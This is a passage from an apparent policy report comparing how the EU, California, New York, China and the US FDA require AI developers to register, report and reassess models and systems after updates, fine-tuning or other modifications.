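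The register may include some performance data in an attachment. Providers of most systems must upload their instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act requires these instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and how the provider measured it. The instructions attached to the entry for a tool that ranks job applicants could therefore include an accuracy figure for that task. The figure would not show whether the general-purpose model inside the tool can also write working malware.

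In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed two fields from the registration entries for systems that fall within a high-risk area but that their providers do not consider high-risk. The fields were a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The EU justified the change by saying that such systems pose no significant risk, so registering them should take less work. Providers must still write down their full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it.

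The saving is small, but outsiders lose useful information. Suppose a provider registers a tool as exempt because it only tidies the formatting of job applications, and a later update makes it also score the applicants. A journalist could previously have compared the product with the provider's published reasons, but the entry now shows only which legal exemption the provider relies on.

It's also unclear whether anyone has to register yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products to 2 August 2028. But it postponed only the first three sections of the relevant chapter, and the registration duty, Article 49, is in the fifth. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. The Business and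 Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* includes a report that registration appears to have been delayed to the second half of 2027, but also notes that Article 49 itself was not postponed.

The later date makes more practical sense. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the earlier date would require companies to register under a category that isn't yet in operation. The main fine for failing to register, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, depends on Article 16, which the Omnibus also postponed. Even after the rules start, the database will have gaps, because the rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

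### California and New York

California's frontier model law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website by the day of deployment. A system card with the same information is enough, and there is no central register.

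Most of the required contents are basic product details: the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also report anything about what the model can do. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes by the model, or loss of control over it. A model could become far better at law or medicine without changing this part of the report.

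In California, large developers define when a model is "substantially modified" in safety frameworks that they write and publish themselves. Suppose the office assistant runs on a frontier model. If the developer's framework counts only new weights as a modification, the developer could add web browsing and code execution without publishing anything. The EU code, by contrast, explicitly lists additional tools as an example of a change that can require an updated report.

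The state can penalise a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so the definition binds the company that wrote it. This gives companies a reason to write a narrow or vague definition. The penalty is also small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be at least 3%.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This does little to keep old records accurate. If a report was accurate at release and someone else's scaffold later makes the model more dangerous, the developer hasn't made a false statement, and the law doesn't expressly require it to correct the report.

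California sets a regular reporting schedule for models that large developers use internally, but not for products they sell. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Developers must report critical safety incidents, whether inside or outside the company, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

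New York has largely copied California's requirements in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original act was different. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires nearly the same transparency report as California's law and also lets developers define for themselves what counts as a substantial modification.

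New York is stricter in a few places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. They need the state's agreement to use a different schedule for the internal-use summaries. The maximum penalty for a second or later violation is $3 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will also create something like a registry. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

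But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. An official could learn from it who owns 5% of a private AI company, but not whether that company's model can write and run code. The New York office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office also has the power to consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for capability data later without a new law.

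### China's filings

China had a working filing system before the EU or any US state did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Providers must amend the filing within ten working days of any change to this information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. Interim measures from 2023 extended these duties to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and added a security assessment.

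This rule, unlike those in the EU and the United States, sets a fixed number of days for correcting an entry. But the deadline applies only when the information the provider filed changes. If an update makes a chatbot much better at programming but leaves its name, purpose and type of algorithm the same, the provider could argue that it has nothing to amend.

The security assessment mostly concerns what a model will produce. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, calls for providers to show that their model refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These tests measure what this report calls propensity, so they would reveal that a chatbot has started to discuss banned subjects, but not that it has learned to find vulnerabilities in software. The standard does call for providers to repeat their own assessment after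 an important update.

The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed, with the provider's name and little technical detail. Fines under the 2022 rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). These sums are negligible for a large company, but the authorities can also order a service to suspend updates to its content, which would be a much heavier penalty.

### Should a report fall due when nothing has happened?

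Under the 2024 registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developers would register a frontier model before deployment and then, twice a year, update the entry or confirm that it is still accurate. The entry would cover the model's size, data, functions and security, the computation used to train and later retrain it, the results of the developer's own tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

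The team tried to limit the work its registry would require. The registry involves no licence or mandatory safety standard, and it relies mainly on information developers already have. Models would be grouped into families, and a developer would have to maintain entries only for the most capable model in each measured area. If one member of a family is best at coding and another at biology, the developer would keep both entries current but would not have to maintain entries for the weaker members. This saves effort, but an investigator whose incident involved a weaker model might find no current entry for it.

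McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing the rules by fining developers a percentage of annual turnover and requiring other companies to check that a model is registered before they use it. The second measure might well be stronger, because an unregistered model would lose its customers. They also want the registry to be confidential, within practical limits. Buyers could then confirm that an entry exists but might not be able to read its capability record.

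Industry's main objection to fixed six-month reporting, which the EU code also uses, is that it isn't based on risk. A report falls due whether or not the model has become more dangerous, and the staff who write it could have spent the time on testing. The code itself partly supports this objection, because it accepts the principle that the detail of reporting should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each point in a model's life.

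The strongest reason for a fixed reporting date is that small changes add up. The office assistant's score on a hacking test might rise from 20% to 32% over four updates, three points at a time. A developer could reasonably judge that no single rise was material, but someone comparing the current product with the last report would see a rise of 12 points. Reporting on a fixed date also captures changes that happen without an update, such as cheaper computation or a better scaffold built outside the company.

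The EU's version is also less rigid than the objection implies. It covers only a developer's most capable models, and the three exceptions remove most of the pointless updates, including those for models that haven't changed or are about to be replaced by a better one. But if a developer decides that nothing has changed, it doesn't have to send an update, so the AI Office can't tell whether the model is unchanged or the developer neglected to report. McKernon and colleagues' proposed confirmation would fix this with little effort, because a named person would have to state that the entry is still accurate and would be accountable if it wasn't.

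A fixed update every six months is not enough on its own, though. At the pace of DeepSeek's releases behind "deepseek-chat", an entry revised only twice a year would be about three versions out of date just before each revision. A single update can also be as large as the one from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, and developers need to report changes of that size when they happen. The fixed date is still useful as a backstop. Letting developers submit a short signed confirmation, and run new tests only where something has changed, would address most of the complaint about wasted effort.

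### Which records describe capability?

The EU's Model Report is the only record now required by law that gives a full account of what a model can do and how testers measured it. Large developers' transparency reports in California, and soon in New York, summarize this information only for catastrophic risks. The EU database mainly holds each system's identity and purpose, with some performance figures in the attached instructions. China's filings also include tests of what a generative model will refuse to produce. New York's disclosure statement identifies the company but doesn't give the purpose of its models.

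| Record | What triggers an update | Deadline | Who sees it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Something materially undermines the case that risk is acceptable | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time; to the AI Office within five business days of company approval | AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Capability data |
| EU Model Report, most capable models | Six months pass, with three exceptions | Every six months | As above | Capability data |
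| EU database | Registered information changes | No number of days | Mostly public | Identity and purpose, some performance data in attachments |
| California transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | By the time of deployment | Public | Identity and purpose; large developers add risk results |
| New York transparency report (from 2027) | New or substantially modified frontier model | By the time of deployment | Public | Identity and purpose; large developers add risk results |
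| New York disclosure statement (from 2027) | Model changes hands, or filed information changes materially | On the change, and at least every two years | State office; list of developers is public | Identity only |
| China's filings | Filed information changes | Ten working days | Regulator, with a short public list | Identity and purpose; generative AI adds refusal tests |
| 2024 registry proposal (not law) | Half a year passes | Twice a year | Government | Capability data |

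## When does a change make an AI system legally new, and who must report it?

Some changes are too large to handle by updating the old entry. Under EU law, the changed product may then count as a new one and need a new assessment. The EU has one test for systems with a high-risk use and another for general-purpose models. Under both, a customer who changes someone else's product can take on a provider's legal duties.

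### The test for high-risk systems

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Later changes are judged against the system as it was assessed.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

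Under *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if the current user keeps it and nobody sells it again. *Recital 128*, a passage explaining the Act's purpose, treats the changed system as new and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which is wider than the Act's definition of substantial modification. If a provider suspects that an update has made its system less accurate but hasn't checked, the update falls within the recital's wording but perhaps not the definition's.

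Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. According to the recital, the provider must also have assessed them. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system might plan for it to adjust every night to new repayment data, and show in the first assessment that it stays at least 85% accurate. If accuracy later falls to 78%, the system has changed beyond what the provider assessed, and the exception no longer applies. Planned changes to systems that don't keep learning can also avoid counting as substantial, because the definition of a substantial change covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

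### Where the test comes from

The AI Act took this idea from product safety law, which already had to settle when an altered machine becomes a new machine. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules. The Blue Guide has three criteria for a modification that creates a new product:

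- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone supplies the changed product or puts it into use.

The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. If the same approach applies to AI, a new assessment could cost much less than the first one.

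The AI Act's test is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require the risk to rise. If a provider narrows a recruitment tool from ranking all applicants to ranking only internship applicants, that arguably changes the intended purpose, although it probably makes the tool less risky. Under the Blue Guide, the same change would not be substantial unless it created a different hazard.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, defines "substantial modification" with the same two parts as the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, as CERRE describes it, the questions are whether an update introduces new threats, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An update that lets the office assistant run code would probably do all three. CERRE recommends borrowing the use of specific questions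 and worked examples, but not the thresholds, because high-risk AI systems must also meet requirements unrelated to security. For example, a recruitment tool can become biased against older applicants without becoming less secure.

### How the test works for a recruitment tool

In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys an AI tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE says these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated them. The tool now has a second purpose that the Act also lists as high-risk, and it relies on kinds of data it wasn't trained or validated on.

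Because the retailer made the changes, it becomes the provider of the modified tool. It must arrange the new assessment and register the tool in the EU database. The vendor must give the retailer the necessary information and reasonable technical access.

CERRE also describes four smaller changes to the same tool and leaves open whether each is substantial.

**Wider use.** The retailer starts using the tool for every job it advertises, without adding data or features. The first assessment covered entry-level shop jobs, so ranking candidates for finance director goes beyond the tool's stated purpose. But recruitment is still the only high-risk use, and CERRE finds the law ambiguous about expansion within a single use. A regulator would have good reason to treat the change as substantial if the vendor had tested the tool only on entry-level applicants, because those results are weak evidence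 of how it ranks candidates for finance director.

**Routine retraining.** HR retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data is the same, but the tool may start to treat groups of applicants differently. If the share of applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist falls from 20% to 14%, the change may affect compliance even if overall accuracy improves. The retailer would have a stronger position if the first assessment had planned for annual retraining and set a limit on such shifts.

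**Changed scoring weights.** The retailer's HR department gives more weight to some skills and lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The vendor evidently expected customers to use these settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. If it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 points and the retailer chooses 40, the tool would run outside the tested range. The retailer could then become a provider even though it changed only settings and no code.

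**A swapped model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. This is the clearest of the four cases because accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements. If the vendor argued that it had foreseen the swap, a sentence in the original paperwork about updating the model "from time to time" would be weak support, since the vendor could not have assessed a model that did not yet exist.

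CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but lets the provider and its customers make more changes later. If the provider chooses a narrow one, some of the cost of reassessment may fall on customers such as the retailer.

To make the test more predictable, CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria, a typology of changes, and lists of example changes that do and don't make a system legally new. Its typology covers changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation using the system. The last category is easy to overlook because the software can stay the same. For example, if the retailer stops having a manager check the tool's rejections, it removes the human oversight that the first assessment relied on.

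### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules don't yet apply to this retailer. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses for which the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027.

Companies also appear to be waiting still for official guidelines on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft leaves compliance duties to later guidance. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). CERRE's paper lists substantial modification among the subjects on which the AI Office was still preparing guidelines. None on that subject seem to have appeared since.

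### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the EU needed another way to decide when someone who modifies it becomes its provider. The AI Act doesn't set the conditions, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base them on training compute, the number of computing operations used in training. A downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who changes the model) becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

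For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 10²³ operations, about 3% of the threshold. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so at the same prices a modifier would need to spend about $17 million on compute before this rule applied.

If a modifier can neither find out how much compute the original developer used nor estimate it from the model's size and training data, the Commission replaces the original figure with one of the Act's general thresholds. The modifier then uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose above 10²³ operations.

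| Original training compute | Systemic risk? | Threshold if the modifier knows the figure | Threshold if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ | No | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | No | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Just over 10²⁵ | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For the largest model in the table, the fallback threshold is one-fiftieth of the normal one. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

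Estimates are also allowed an error margin of 30%. A modifier that reports 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 3.6 × 10²⁴, which would put it above the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

### What a modifier must report

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own modification. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this means adding information about the changes to the existing technical documentation, summarising the new training data, and having a copyright policy for that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The model's documentation may then be split between two companies, and a regulator would need both parts to understand what the modified version can do.

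The duties are heavier if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the risk assessment and other duties of a systemic-risk provider. The notification must include the compute figure, to two significant figures (e.g. 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations), and the method of estimating it, but it doesn't have to include test results unless the modifier disputes the classification. The Commission may therefore learn how much compute someone used on a model before it learns which capabilities improved.

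A modifier below the threshold has none of these duties, but it may have others if it builds the model into a high-risk system, as the vendor of the recruitment tool did.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights, which can make it unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the original developer keeps that control, it may be responsible for the modification even though the customer chose the training data.

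### Why compute is a weak measure of change

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Evidence on fine-tuning suggests that compute is an especially poor proxy when an existing model is changed. Toolformer's fine-tuning used less than a three-hundredth of the compute that would trigger the one-third rule, yet it let the model beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests.

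Changes outside the weights, such as a new scaffold, a new tool, a larger inference budget or a weaker safety filter, use no training compute but can still affect what a system can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly twice as high on SWE-bench Verified in its best scaffold as in its worst. Conversely, someone could use more than a third of the original compute to train a model on Finnish court records and barely affect its ability to write malware.

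The rules for counting compute cause further problems. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count, and neither does the compute that generated the answers if they are publicly accessible. A modifier could therefore gain a lot of capability while staying well below the threshold. Merging combines the weights of existing models and needs little new computation, but the Commission counts the compute that trained those weights. A hobbyist who merges two large models on a home computer might therefore exceed the threshold.

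Under the guidelines, the threshold is only an indicator, and the legal test is whether the modified model differs significantly from the original in its range of abilities, its skill at them, or its systemic risk. A modification that uses little compute but has a large effect seems to meet that test, and the guidelines call for judging each case on its facts. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the rule more rigidly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. A company that stays below the threshold could reasonably rely on that answer, although the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

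### Why the Commission set a high bar

The Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt existing models without taking on a model provider's duties. Otherwise, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts would need to prepare documentation meant for a model developer. Compute is also easier to estimate than capability, especially for a small company without a testing team.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under a fixed threshold, a company that fine-tuned a large model might become a provider while one that fine-tuned a small model on the same data would not.

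Another reason is that, in the Commission's view, an original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original developer should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. That division is sensible for common kinds of fine-tuning, which a developer can try out before release, but less so for an unusual dataset or a method invented two years later.

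The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It may revise the rule as companies use more compute to modify models. For now, a registry that relied on this rule for reports of modified models would include very few of them.

### The original developer's changes never create a new model

None of these thresholds applies to the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a huge amount of general data. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, whether before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, which the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sums up as "never a new model".

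Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve its programming ability. The total compute has tripled and the model's abilities may have changed greatly, but legally it is still the same model. If another company made the same kind of improvement to the original model with a fifth of the additional compute, 4 × 10²⁴ operations, that company would become the provider of a modified model.

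The Commission had considered treating both companies alike. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the 2025 draft would have counted a changed model as new whenever the same organisation used more than a third of the original compute to change it. The final version dropped this rule because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

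The broad definition helps keep records current. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing that risk, which signatories of the EU code do partly through Model Report updates. It can't argue that an improved version is too similar to the old one to need attention, or that its duties ended when it launched a new version.

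It also has two drawbacks. First, one legal model can include many versions with very different abilities, so a registry with one entry per model would need a separate capability record for each version. Second, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this later deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A much more capable version released in late 2026 could therefore still fall under the later deadline if it came from the same pre-training run.

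### Changes that neither test catches

The office assistant from the first section can gain new abilities without meeting either test. It is a general office product without a high-risk purpose, so it has never had a conformity assessment that could serve as the baseline for a substantial modification. Adding web browsing and code execution uses no training compute, so the one-third rule doesn't apply either. The company would have to report the new abilities only if it also developed the underlying model, that model carried systemic risk, and the change was material enough to require an updated Model Report.

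CERRE identifies the missing baseline as a general problem for systems built on general-purpose models. Such a system can still become high-risk if someone gives it a high-risk purpose. For instance, a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In a less clear example from CERRE, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some start asking it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills. The company may gradually end up with a recruitment system without anyone deciding to deploy one.

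A strict rule for such cases would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk AI, while a loose one would let companies avoid the rules by leaving the decision to individual employees. AI agents make the problem harder, because an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing candidates as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment.

#### Nobody has to tell the original provider

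CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a third party that modifies an AI system to tell the original provider. If the modified system is high-risk, the new provider has to register it, so the original provider might find out from the EU database. Other changes may leave no public record. A developer that serves thousands of customers through an online interface often can't see what those customers build.

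The original provider of an ordinary AI system can also avoid its duty to help the new provider by clearly specifying that others must not make the system high-risk. This protects a company that never wanted its chatbot used for recruitment, but it may leave the new provider with less information for its assessment. A separate rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and help they will give. That rule has no such exemption, and CERRE considers it unclear which of the two rules prevails.

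#### One update can change several systems

In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when advising on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

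The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for this kind of update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But suppose the threshold for high risk is 5%, and the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimated risk from 6% to 4%. System C now applies its looser alarm settings to that patient and may warn the nurses later than it would have before the update. Nobody has changed System C, and its registry entry still describes System C on its own as accurately as before.

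The hospital is the only party certain to know that the four systems are connected. A registry could ask providers to list the outputs their product relies on from other AI systems. This would at least warn System C's vendor to retest when System A changes, but it wouldn't reveal every combination that hospitals build for themselves.

#### Trial versions may escape the record

Developers often test an update by giving it to a random share of users while the rest keep the old version. CERRE notes that such a trial might count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a written plan, registration and participants' informed consent, but no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a tenth of users receive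 an update in a trial, a single registry entry could therefore be wrong for that tenth.

#### Small changes can add up

A provider can also make a series of updates, none substantial on its own, that together make a system very different from the one first assessed. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether such updates add up to a substantial modification. The reviewer would compare the current system with the one first assessed, rather than with its previous version.

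CERRE acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden but doesn't estimate by how much. The increase would depend mostly on the tests. A provider that had kept its original test questions and scoring software could rerun them fairly easily, and would need a fuller assessment only if the results had changed too much. A provider that hadn't kept them might have to reconstruct the baseline first.

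CERRE presents the periodic check as a backstop to a permissive rule that would keep most routine updates outside the substantial modification regime. Its members include companies as well as regulators, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although CERRE states that these companies bear no responsibility for its contents. Companies that frequently update their products have an interest in the permissive rule, which would leave gradual changes unexamined without the periodic check.

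### Derivatives of open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, fine-tune it, merge it with others or remove its safeguards, and upload the result for someone else to modify again. Each person in such a chain could stay below one-third of the original model's training compute, even if the final model is very different from the first.

The provider of a general-purpose model in an online repository is normally the person or company that developed and uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. Someone who uploads a derivative model becomes a provider only under the one-third rule, so most uploaders of fine-tuned models have no duty to document what they changed.

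A modifier that crosses the threshold may still not have to keep a record of the model's capabilities. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from maintaining technical documentation, which would otherwise include test results, and from giving documentation to companies that build on the model. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A regulator could therefore find out what kinds of text the modified model was trained on, but not how well it writes software.

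The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to pay. Models with systemic risk can't get the exemption even if they meet these conditions.

Several parties could help report changes to open-weight models. Modifiers know best what they changed, but many are individuals with no money for testing, and a duty to register every experiment would mostly produce paperwork about models that nobody uses. The original developer has more resources but can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Repository hosts see every upload on their own sites and can count downloads, so they would be well placed to ask each uploader which model they started from and what they changed, and to tell a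 regulator when a derivative becomes popular.

The regulator or an outside tester could then test the popular derivatives, because their weights are public, and keep copies to retest years later. This would not cover derivatives that companies keep on their own servers. For those, the regulator would usually depend on the company that made the change, which in most cases has no duty to report it.

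## How do medical device regulators approve changes in advance?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,247 medical devices with AI by July 2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer that changes one of these devices normally either applies to the FDA again or documents the change in its own files. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a list of future changes together with the device.

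### The ordinary rule for software changes

Over 90% of AI devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval instead, and devices without a predicate can use a procedure called De Novo.

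Once a device has 510(k) clearance, its manufacturer needs a new one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into questions for manufacturers to work through. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to restore the device to its cleared specifications, usually needs no new clearance. For other changes, the manufacturer asks:

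- Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control?
- Does it require new or different protections against such harm?
- Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

If any answer is yes, the manufacturer will probably have to apply again.

The rule covers improvements too. A company that retrains a tumour detector to find significantly more tumours will probably need a new 510(k), even if the new version passes every test, because the rule depends on what the change could do. If tests of a seemingly minor change give unexpected results, the manufacturer has to reconsider whether to apply.

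For each change, the manufacturer compares the new version with the device the FDA last cleared, not just with the previous version. This helps catch small changes that add up, as CERRE's proposed periodic check would for AI systems.

If a change doesn't need a new 510(k), the manufacturer must still test and document it, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the records. These duties come from the FDA's quality system rules, which since February 2026 have largely followed the international standard ISO 13485. When the manufacturer next submits a 510(k), it should also describe any smaller changes made since the last clearance that are of a kind a first application would mention.

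Until then, the FDA's public summary describes the last version the agency cleared. A hospital couldn't tell from the summary how many changes, if any, the manufacturer had made since, but an investigator could find out by asking for the files.

### What goes into a change plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists changes that a manufacturer may later make to a device without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress put it into law on 29 December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers medical devices with or without AI. It lets the FDA require labelling, set performance requirements for the changes, and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

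The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Its summary of the *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The 2024 version has the same structure and explains each part at length.

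The plan begins by describing the proposed modifications, which the FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "retrain the model on new scans from the same types of machine to reduce false alarms" could be suitable, but "improve the software" would be too vague. The plan could also propose making the software work with more cameras, or improving it for a group of patients within the population it already serves.

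The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same update or some will get a version adapted to their patients. It must say whether a person will approve each change or the software will update itself. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests setting clear limits on how much they can change the device.

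The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new cases that represent the device's patients, and how it will establish the right answer for each case. It also has to keep the test cases away from the people and software doing the training, so that prior exposure doesn't inflate the scores.
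- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will start a retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or signs that incoming data has shifted.
- **Performance tests.** It sets the measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- **Updates.** It describes how it will install the new version, inform and train users, revise the labelling, and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer could return devices to an earlier version.

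Finally, the impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes could affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, a manufacturer might plan to make an image reader faster and extend it to cheaper cameras. Each change could pass its own tests, yet the faster model could do badly on the lower-quality images from those cameras.

Under a plan, the FDA does much of its work at the start, reviewing the methods and pass marks before it has seen the modified device. The manufacturer later produces the test results it would otherwise have submitted and keeps them in its own records. The FDA can inspect these results, but the manufacturer doesn't automatically send them with each update.

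### One retraining that passes and one that fails

In a hypothetical example, the FDA authorises a device that reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show a collapsed lung. At the time, the device flags 90% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The authorisation includes a plan that allows retraining on new X-rays from the same types of machine.

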